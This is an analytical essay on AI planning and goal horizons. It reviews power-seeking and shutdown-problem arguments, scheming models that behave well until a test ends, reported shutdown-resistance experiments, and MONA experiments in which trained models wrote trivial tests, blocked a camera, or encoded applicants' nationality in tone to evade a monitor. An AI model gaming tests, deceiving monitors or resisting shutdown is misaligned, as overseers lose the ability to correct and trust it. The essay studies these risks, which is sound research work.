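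Models also perform worse on tasks that have no clear test of success. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, much like the early commitment Wang and colleagues describe. But weak ideas can come from poor judgement about the present as easily as from a failure to look ahead, and neither set of results shows which was the cause.

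*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those suggested by OpenAI's data and 41 times those suggested by Google's. Faisal, using the same data, puts the internal figures at about 16 and 9 minutes. Naam is an investor arguing against forecasts of rapid AI progress, and the internal tasks differ from METR's in much more than length. Still, the gap shows how strongly a time horizon depends on the kind of work.

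### Running a simulated business

In simulated businesses, later decisions depend more on earlier ones than they do in most tests. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine over many simulated days. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is easy, but money spent on the wrong goods can't be used for the next order.

In the first experiments, every model failed in some runs. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, react to the resulting confusion, and rarely get back to running the business. These failures showed no clear link to when the record grew too long for the model to take in at once, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain them. They look more like the failed repairs in the knowledge graph than like a lack of distant plans. Success in such a simulation does not clearly show foresight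 either, since an agent that reorders whenever stock runs low can earn a steady profit while looking only one delivery ahead.

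## What catastrophic-risk arguments assume about horizon

The best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe describe agents that plan for the long term. "Long term" can refer to lookahead depth, the goal horizon or the training horizon. An argument may depend on one of these being long but very little on the others, and some dangers can arise even when all three are short.

### Agents that plan and understand power

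One of the most detailed arguments comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
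- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", a report by Joseph Carlsmith, considers systems that meet three conditions: they have advanced capabilities, they make plans using a model of the world, and that model represents the effects of gaining power over people and the environment. MuZero meets the second condition. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, fails the third because its model covers only a Go board. Carlsmith argues that a system that meets all three and has flawed objectives will usually have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. In 2021 he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

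None of the conditions requires a long horizon. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume long-term objectives, and a system can meet the conditions while planning only a single action. Long-term objectives do strengthen the incentive to seek power. Power takes time to acquire and use, so an agent with distant goals gains more from it and can more easily justify a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well until people deploy it.

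How short a goal horizon must be to be safe depends on what the agent can do in that time. Carlsmith observes that most people would never try to start a billion-dollar company but would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque. An agent that cares only about the next hour has no use for a plan that takes a year, but it might take power if it could do so in ten minutes. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did this on a tiny scale. They were rewarded only for hiding or for finding the hiders, yet they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because controlling these objects earned them more reward within the same game.

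Lookahead depth probably matters more to this argument than the three conditions suggest. Game-playing networks can play well with little search because they have practised, but no agent can practise taking power from humanity. An agent attempting it would have to work out many unfamiliar steps in advance or generalise from much smaller conflicts. Hamrick and colleagues found that one-step search did badly on actions the agent had rarely tried.

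### Agents that could wait for a test to end

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, define a long-term planning agent as one that prefers whichever plan it expects to serve its goal better over a long period. They argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, because testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and giving it a real chance to take control during a test would itself be dangerous.

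This argument works only if the agent's goal horizon extends beyond the test. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 by misbehaving immediately, after which people shut it down, or 10 by behaving well throughout a 100-step test and misbehaving afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is better only if 10γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 1, so γ must be above about 0.977. An agent with γ = 0.95 would misbehave during the test, where people could catch it.

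If the test takes up the whole episode, waiting also requires a goal that extends beyond the episode. Without one, the agent has no reason to wait, however many steps it can look ahead. Whether training on short episodes can produce such goals is a separate question.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the informal argument into mathematics. They fix an environment and ask how the best policy changes with the reward function. A state's power, in their definition, is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

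$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here V*_R is the value function of the best policy for the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless future. For such an agent, only the endpoint matters, which is either a single state it never leaves or a loop of states it repeats forever. The theorem compares two sets of these endpoints, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Under some conditions on how the sets overlap with other endpoints, shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces at least as many versions that favour the larger set as favour the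 smaller one.

Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so average-reward agents tend to avoid it. In one Pac-Man position, going left leads to death, while the other directions leave thousands of endpoints reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

The results for discounted reward are more limited. Because power changes continuously with γ, an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But this doesn't establish how often that action is optimal, which Turner and colleagues leave to future work. They prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal for every γ from 0 to 1, but only if the possibilities after one action include a step-for-step copy of those after another. They acknowledge that few environments have this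 symmetry.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ near 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

The main theorem assumes an infinite goal horizon but doesn't require the agent to look ahead, because a network could follow an optimal policy just by recognising each state.

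### A choice between shutdown and three futures

A small example shows how much patience the effect requires. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent state, or continue. Continuing leads through a hub to a choice of three other permanent states. All five states have rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Let r₀ be the reward for the shutdown state, h the reward for the hub and M the highest of the other three. Multiplied by 1−γ, the two options are worth

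$$\text{shutdown: } r_0 \qquad\qquad \text{continuing: } (1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma M$$

As γ approaches 1, the hub's reward stops affecting the choice, and the agent continues whenever M is greater than r₀. Each of the four permanent states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so 3/4 of reward functions favour continuing. As γ approaches 0, the agent compares only the rewards of the two possible next states, which are the hub and shutdown. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the share falls to 1/2.

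If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the share is 1/2 + γ/4, because the probability that r₀ is below the value of continuing equals that value, and h averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4. At γ = 0.9, where 1/(1−γ) is only 10 steps, the share is 72.5%.

The effect appears at such a low γ because the three futures are so close. If the agent has to pass through k hub states with rewards of their own, the share becomes 1/2 + γᵏ/4:

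| Discount factor γ | 1 hub state | 10 hub states | 100 hub states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 72.6% | 59.2% |
| 0.999 | 75.0% | 74.8% | 72.6% |

An agent tends to avoid shutdown only if it is patient enough to value the point where its extra options bring reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it behaves almost like a perfectly patient agent if that point is one step away, but has practically no tendency to avoid shutdown if that point is 100 steps away.

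With a single hub and the uniform distribution, power in Turner and colleagues' sense is 3/4 at the hub and 1/2 at the shutdown state for every γ. Continuing therefore always leads to more power than shutting down, but an impatient agent often has no reason to continue.

For a very patient agent, the share also rises with the number of permanent states beyond the hub. With n such states, it is n/(n+1), so 999 states would bring it to 99.9%.

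### How much a patient agent would pay to avoid shutdown

An agent that prefers to continue might still accept shutdown if preventing it meant giving up too much. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that, under certain conditions, more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate a shutdown button. Manipulation here includes causing the button to be pressed, since some agents may prefer to be shut down.

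Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now. Suppose also that people will shut it down after this step unless it spends this step stopping them. If a step without discoveries makes no difference to the agent, it will give up the 50 facts to avoid shutdown and find the 101.

With ordinary discounting, the price is easy to calculate. If every later step would bring the same benefit u, avoiding permanent shutdown is worth

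$$u\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{u\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Tampering with the button gives the agent 9 steps' worth of benefit at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. Securing the button so that tampering takes 50 steps of work would deter only the agent with γ = 0.9.

The theorem that links preferences about shutdown to behaviour requires almost no lookahead. It assumes that the agent predicts what it would do one step later. The agent must also have preferences about everything that could follow, but a value function could supply these, as it does for an agent that searches only one step.

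Thornley suggests training impatient agents by discounting later reward, but notes that less patient agents are generally less useful. The approach works only if people can ensure that an agent would have to give up more to manipulate the shutdown button than it would be willing to.

Another approach keeps the agent patient but removes its preference for a longer run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs and to collect coins efficiently in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such agents miss the coins they could have collected by choosing the longer run more often. Even so, the experiments show that an agent can plan well for a whole run without trying to prolong it.

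### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorem about average reward describes optimal agents, but trained networks in complex environments are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) therefore extends the results to a wide range of decision-making procedures. These procedures can all be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters, as can many useful training methods.

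Krakovna and Kramár (2023) apply the idea to trained agents more directly. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut itself down or move to states it can keep returning to. If γ is high enough, most of the reward functions it might have learned favour avoiding shutdown.

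Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because networks apply what they have learned to similar situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. This is a strong objection, but it doesn't show that agents will generalise the way people want. Thorstad accepts that it may be wise to include more shutdown requests and catastrophic risks in training.

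Counting reward functions has a more basic problem, which Thorstad (2026) illustrates with Dreamland in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Instead of a single shutdown state, the agent can enter a large network of harmless states that it can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favour Dreamland. In the small example above, replacing the shutdown state with a choice of nine permanent states would reduce the share of reward functions that favours continuing from 3/4 to 1/4 for a very patient agent, although little would have changed for people worried about the agent.

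The 3/4 is therefore not the probability that a real agent resists shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers try to choose good ones. Their theorems show that an agent can resist shutdown without an unusual goal such as a desire to survive, but they cannot show how often training produces goals that lead to resistance.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

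Even an agent that resists shutdown may not want to take over the world. Thorstad points out that money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent could likewise value power without valuing it enough to disempower humanity. It could even use power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, to help people.

Carlsmith's reply applies to agents whose objectives are already flawed. Such an agent would understand how power could serve its objectives, but would have to disregard plans to gain power every time. Training might achieve this, but Carlsmith considers it delicate to rely on. Thornley has a similar worry about training agents not to tamper with a shutdown button. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it was punished for, and then build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real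 one. Its aversion could also be too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that a request to shut down should itself change the agent's mind, because an agent that cares about what people want would take an urgent request as evidence that continuing could do serious harm. This is a good reason to expect such an agent to cooperate, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Thorstad also reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up cancer research. Against this kind of evidence, Turner argues that an AI can know what people want without acting on it.

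The main disagreement is therefore about how much training makes an agent care about people. How much is enough depends on the agent's goal horizon. Avoiding shutdown is worth 9 steps of progress to an agent with γ = 0.9 and 99 steps to one with γ = 0.99, so an aversion to tampering that outweighs 50 steps would restrain only the first agent.

### Dangers that need no long horizon

An agent can game a test even if its goals don't extend beyond the current task. Carlsmith's examples include a boat in a racing game that drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly, and a robot hand, trained on human ratings, that learned to look as if it was grasping an object. In both cases, the training horizon only had to be long enough to include the score. The harm can last much longer than the task. If an agent fakes a safety test, people may rely on the tested product for years, even though the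 agent didn't take those years into account.

Shutdown resistance can be just as short-sighted. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The simplest explanation for most of the resistance is that the models were trying to finish their assigned task, which requires a goal horizon of only a few maths problems.

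Very capable systems could also do great damage quickly. Carlsmith mentions designing a new virus and using automated weapons, neither of which necessarily requires long-term goals.

Harm can also build up from many systems, each with a short horizon. Turner imagines thousands of narrow AI systems that compete for people's attention as social media feeds do now. Each might aim only to keep someone watching a little longer, but together they become almost impossible to remove, and humanity loses control of its future. Turner considers the details implausible and uses the scenario to illustrate a type of risk.

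Carlsmith thinks that systems that don't seek power are much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, because they don't resist when people try to correct them. This argument is persuasive for a single system, such as a faulty controller that cuts off one town's electricity, but less so for thousands of profitable products, because their owners may resist correction even if the systems do not.

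### What each danger requires

The main reason to think that today's risk is low is that models' capabilities are limited, not that their horizons are short. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training, but it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Of Carlsmith's conditions, advanced capability is the one that current models most clearly fail to meet, and capabilities are improving quickly.

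The table gives the minimum horizons that each danger seems to require. Several entries are inferences, because the arguments are rarely explicit about all three.

| Threat model | Training horizon | Lookahead depth | Goal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a test | Until the score arrives | None, if training has rewarded the trick before | End of the task |
| Tampering with oversight over several steps | Long enough to reward the preparation | Little, if the agent learned the steps in training | End of the task |
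| Resisting shutdown to finish a task | One task | About one step | End of the task |
| Harm from many short-sighted systems | Short | Little or none | Short for each system |
| Paying to prevent a later shutdown | Not specified | One step, with good value estimates | Long enough for the later gains to exceed the cost |
| Avoiding shutdown to keep options open | Not part of the theorems | None | Long enough to reach the extra options; endless in the main theorem |
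| Behaving well until a test is over | Unclear, since the payoff comes after the test | Enough to recognise the test and what follows it | Beyond the test |
| Taking power from humanity by an unfamiliar plan | Not specified | Probably many steps | Usually long, but shorter for an agent that can act very fast |

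## Whether training on short tasks keeps an agent's goals short

An agent that behaves well only until a test is over must care about something that comes after the test. Training on short episodes never directly teaches an agent to care about later events, because no reward depends on what happens after an episode ends. Researchers disagree about whether agents could develop such long-term goals anyway, and about whether developers will want agents that have them.

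### The case for short-term systems

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI with long-term goals would have no great advantage over people. They call a goal long-term if it takes planning on the scale of a world takeover, over long periods and among many other agents. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification count as short-term, because people can judge the result on its own merits.

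Barak and Edelman argue that humanity could lose control to AI only if a powerful AI has long-term goals and, in several key areas, such systems are far more useful than AI with only short-term goals. The second condition matters because people facing a hostile AI would have AI tools of their own, which they could use, for example, to make computer systems much harder to hack. Barak and Edelman accept the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the second.

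Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is chaotic. Detailed weather simulations beat simple methods over days to weeks, but their advantage fades in longer forecasts. If business and politics are similar, greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy. They compare a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers to a firm run entirely by AI. They expect AI to be far better than people at engineering but to have little or no advantage as chief executive.

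They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. These scores are weak evidence because they show who gets the job, not how much better a more intelligent person would do it.

The argument from chaos is stronger, but it limits only how far ahead planning is useful. An agent can still pursue a distant goal by acquiring money and influence, which are useful however events turn out, and by revising its plans along the way. A comment on the essay adds that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works. People who rely on their own AI tools for defence also need those tools to be trustworthy, because the defence fails if the tools share the attacker's flaws.

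### Why short training might produce short goals

Barak and Edelman also expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, because long tasks provide too little to learn from. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 1 in 23,000 attempts get through 1,000 actions without reaching one.

A system trained on short tasks should reliably develop a long-term goal only if that goal helps with the short-term objective. Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that earns a reward for each module that passes its tests. If it also writes the tests for its own future work once in use, it could write a faulty test that lowers its score now but makes later tasks easier. Barak and Edelman consider this worry unfounded, because training rewarded each task separately and never the total over several tasks.

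GPT-3's behaviour fits the view that training on short tasks keeps a model's goals short. A model that maximised its total prediction score over a long text might write "blah" over and over, accepting a few bad predictions at the start because each further "blah" would soon be easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because it learned to predict each next token of human-written text.

The authors concede that training on short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals. They think preventing this would be easier than giving the right goals to an AI that people deliberately build to care about the long term.

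### What has changed since 2022

Progress since then has weakened the premise about training. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it to train language models on tasks with many steps, and METR estimates the task-completion time horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Pretraining helps explain this progress, because a model that starts with sensible actions reaches fewer dead ends.

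This progress does little to weaken the argument from chaos. A week-long programming task is still short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense if tests can judge the result, and they predicted that AI would excel at engineering. If AI clearly outperformed people at strategies that take years to evaluate, that would count against their argument. Barak has since joined OpenAI's alignment team. A March 2026 post on his blog, Windows on Theory (2026), described capabilities as still improving exponentially, which is compatible with the earlier claims about goals.

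### When people catch the cheating later

The main reply to the essay describes how short-term systems could become long-term ones. In its example, a company judges an AI programmer by how its code performs in the first hour after release. This is often more informative than reading the code, but it also rewards code that falsifies performance figures or suppresses users' complaints. Weeks later, the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI not to do it again.

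The AI could learn not to tamper at all, or it could learn to avoid only tampering that people would eventually discover. Both lessons fit the training data equally well. An AI that learned the second lesson has to care how its work will look weeks later, although the company wanted only good code.

Selection could have the same effect without retraining. If 95 of 100 systems cared only about the first hour and 5 cared about the long run, the 95 would get caught taking short-term opportunities to tamper, and the company would keep the other 5.

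The paper argues that such tampering harms the companies themselves, which gives them good reason to investigate. Polluters can ignore climate change because most of the harm falls on others, but a company with a dishonest AI is more like one with a dishonest employee or unreliable accounts. The AI would also have to hide its tampering from nearly everyone, which would be hard even for a system with superhuman abilities.

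This answer gives a good reason to expect companies to notice tampering, but the critic's argument already assumes that they notice some of it. The danger is in how they respond, because retraining can easily remove the visible problem, and a company may not be able to tell whether its AI has become honest or just more careful. It would be safer to stop training on results from real use, as the authors suggest, though this gives up useful information about which code works.

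### How a goal could outgrow the episode

A model might also acquire a goal that extends beyond the training episode without any late correction. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. It defines an episode as the period over which an action's consequences can affect training. By this definition, the episode in the company example above lasted several weeks, not one hour.

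One reason to expect goals that extend beyond the training episode is that goals have no time limit by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and may keep that goal after time runs out. A model that collects gold coins in a game could learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. If it has no information about anything outside the current game, this goal produces the same behaviour as the goal of getting as many coins as possible in that game.

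The model may later learn that it is in training and that training can change its goals. It then has a reason to behave as its developers want, so that its goal survives until it has more freedom. A long-term goal could also appear after the model understands its situation, for example if a scientific AI develops the goal of understanding as much of the universe as possible.

A model may learn to measure time in actions, such as finishing a task within 100 clicks, rather than in hours or days. It is unclear how such a limit would carry over to real-world work. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that extend beyond the training episode somewhat more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it respects a limit in calendar time.

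Training might even create a long-term goal because the goal leads the model to score better. Suppose a model has a short-term curiosity that sometimes distracts it from its task. If that curiosity extended far into the future, the model might do every task well to protect its chance of satisfying the curiosity later. But training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step would have to improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that extending the curiosity slightly further into the future would do so. Carlsmith compares the change to making someone who mainly wants to spend time with family devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting their brain. Still, Carlsmith doesn't rule out that training could create a long-term goal this way, because intuitions about what small changes can achieve are unreliable.

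### Why training might remove such goals

Training also works against beyond-episode goals, because it penalises a model whenever pursuing them reduces its reward. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem fails the task if it spends that time writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve it.

Developers can look for goals that extend beyond the episode by offering the model a trade. Suppose it can take 5 coins now or give them up for 50 after the episode ends. A model that wants coins over all time takes the 50 and scores nothing in the episode, so training weakens that goal. This method works best before the model understands that it is in training. Afterwards, the same model may take the 5 coins to avoid being changed. Carlsmith therefore considers the timing important, and leaves open whether developers would test thoroughly enough.

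Barak and Edelman offer another reason for optimism. A model with a long-term goal has to work out in each episode that doing the task well serves that goal. A model whose goal is the task itself can learn directly from experience over many episodes, which should usually give better results. They add that their argument fails only if long-term goals arise almost every time. The critic replies that occasional long-term goals would still matter if people could not recognise them, particularly if models with short-term goals worked less well in practice.

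### When developers want long-term goals

Developers may also train for long-term goals on purpose. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants an AI to maximise the company's profits over the next year. Training on many year-long episodes would take too long, so the company rewards short-term behaviour that its staff expect to raise later profits. If this works as intended, the AI comes to care about profits long after any training episode ends.

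The training may instead teach the AI to please the people who judge it. The judges may also fail to tell apart goals with very different consequences, such as making a profit and making a profit at other people's expense. A reward based on the results three years later could differ between these goals, but one based on a forecast of those results might not.

Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because it gets more practice in thinking about distant consequences. The basic argument against such goals still applies, though, because even a month-long episode gives the model no direct reason to care about the distant future.

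### Thinking about the future and caring about it

This suspicion depends on how closely planning and goals are connected. Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean system, one part stores the goal and another works out how to achieve it, so developers could replace a long-term goal with a short-term one without changing the system's planning ability. In a messy system, the goal is spread across many habits, beliefs and patterns of attention, so training the system to take the distant future into account may also move it closer to having goals about that future.

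Barak and Edelman's side replies that either kind of system should be less dangerous than it seems. If the goal is separate from planning, developers may be able to act on it directly and discourage long-term goals. If goals and planning are thoroughly mixed, it would be surprising if the system consistently pursued one long-term goal. Its behaviour might instead come from many rules of thumb, only some of which serve any goal.

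This objection is strongest against an AI that single-mindedly pursues one distant outcome. It is less reassuring about the clean case, because nobody has shown how to find a goal inside an advanced model and shorten it. Language models learn a good deal about how events unfold over years by predicting one token at a time, so knowledge of the future does not require long-term training.

The same messiness that ties how an agent thinks to what it cares about also has the benefit of making a sudden change of goals less likely. If a long-term goal requires many supporting habits, training has more to change before an agent with short-term goals starts scheming for the future.

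### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Training an agent to be short-sighted is of little use if it then cannot do long tasks. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) aims to keep the training horizon short and rely on an overseer for foresight. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to counter reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence.

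In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

This is the immediate reward plus all the discounted rewards that follow until the last step, T. Under MONA, it maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

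Suppose covering a camera brings an agent nothing now but lets it collect an extra reward ten steps later. Ordinary training credits that later reward to covering the camera, so the agent becomes more likely to do it. MONA credits covering the camera only with the overseer's approval. The overseer does not have to recognise the action as cheating, because an action that appears to serve no purpose earns no approval.

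In principle, the agent can still act with great foresight. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals that state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

### Tests that an agent writes for itself

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in how far back training passed the rewards.

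One setting closely resembles Barak and Edelman's AI programmer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The model earned a reward based on the share of these tests its code passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

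Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward and did better on those tests.

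The experiment supports Barak and Edelman's claim that an agent rewarded for each step separately does not learn to sacrifice one step for another. But this protection was easily lost. When a single episode covered both steps and training passed the reward back from the second to the first, the model learned to make that sacrifice, a possibility Barak and Edelman had considered an unfounded worry.

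### Loan decisions and hidden information

In another setting, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers invented applications in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

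The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It described the same facts more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, then used the tone of the summary to decide. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its reward fell sharply. The MONA model reached roughly 0.4, and the swap made no difference to it. Each method had five runs.

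The monitor did not teach the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

### Blocking a camera

The last setting, Camera Dropbox, was a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent could push two boxes into a hole. Each box earned a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.01 from the reward. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both.

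Here the researchers varied how many steps of reward the training counted. With one step, as in MONA, the agent did not block the camera. With more steps, blocking became more common. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer training horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without cheating. When the way of cheating was more complicated, the horizon could also be longer before the agent learned to cheat.

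*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the exact rates from the original result files for agents trained with PPO. Heath also tested approval from simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour, because a real overseer would not have perfect foresight.

| Training method | Blocks the camera to cheat | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
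| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent usually failed at the task, so it had little opportunity to cheat. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training could make the agent more capable, bring the cheating back, or both.

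Farquhar and colleagues also tried a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary training to lead the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but did not settle on it under either ordinary training or MONA, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

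An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that are good for reasons the overseer cannot see. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because the overseer would not approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose cheating people may be unable to detect. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they consider monitoring and correction sufficient.

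Approval that depends on outcomes can undo the benefit of short-sighted training, even though the agent still optimises only one step. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned. Developers are still under pressure to use outcomes, since actual results are often the most informative feedback they have.

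MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers or flattering the user. Each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. Training over a somewhat longer horizon doesn't always improve results. In one constructed task, an agent that optimised one step earned 91, while an agent that optimised two earned −91.

MONA removes a reward for multi-step cheating but does not guarantee that a model's goals are short-term. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may cheat this way for other reasons, such as a character that developers gave it in earlier training. A model that already had a long-term goal could also seek approval to protect that goal. Approval also resembles the rewards in Carlsmith's example, where the company rewards behaviour it expects to be profitable later, so it could teach a model to care about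 the distant results that the overseer has in mind. None of the MONA experiments tested whether approval has this effect, because they measured what agents did within an episode.

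## How to measure an agent's horizon

Each kind of horizon needs its own method of measurement, and some methods don't involve testing the agent's behaviour. Researchers can count a task's steps, determine the training horizon from the discount factor and the episode length, and estimate the effective horizon by running GORP. METR has a separate procedure for measuring its task-completion time horizon. Lookahead depth and the goal horizon are harder to measure, because an agent that cannot predict a distant reward often behaves just like one that gives that reward no weight.

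### Offering a larger reward later

A simple test can separate the two. The agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of R after n steps. The tester lengthens the delay until the agent switches to the immediate reward, then repeats the procedure with a larger R. An agent with discount factor γ waits as long as Rγⁿ is greater than 1, so it switches at

$$n^* = \frac{\ln R}{-\ln \gamma}$$

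With γ = 0.9, the switch comes at about 6.6 steps for R = 2 and 13.2 for R = 4. An agent that searches five steps and has no value function never finds a reward further away, so it switches at five steps however large the reward is.

Some agents discount hyperbolically, valuing a reward of R that is n steps away at R/(1 + kn), where k sets how steeply the value falls. They switch from the delayed reward to an immediate reward of 1 when the delay exceeds (R − 1)/k steps.

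| Agent | R = 2 | R = 4 | R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts with γ = 0.9 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| Discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.152 | 6.6 | 19.7 | 46.1 |
| Searches five steps, no discounting | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Discounts with γ = 0.9 and searches ten steps | 6.6 | 10 | 10 |
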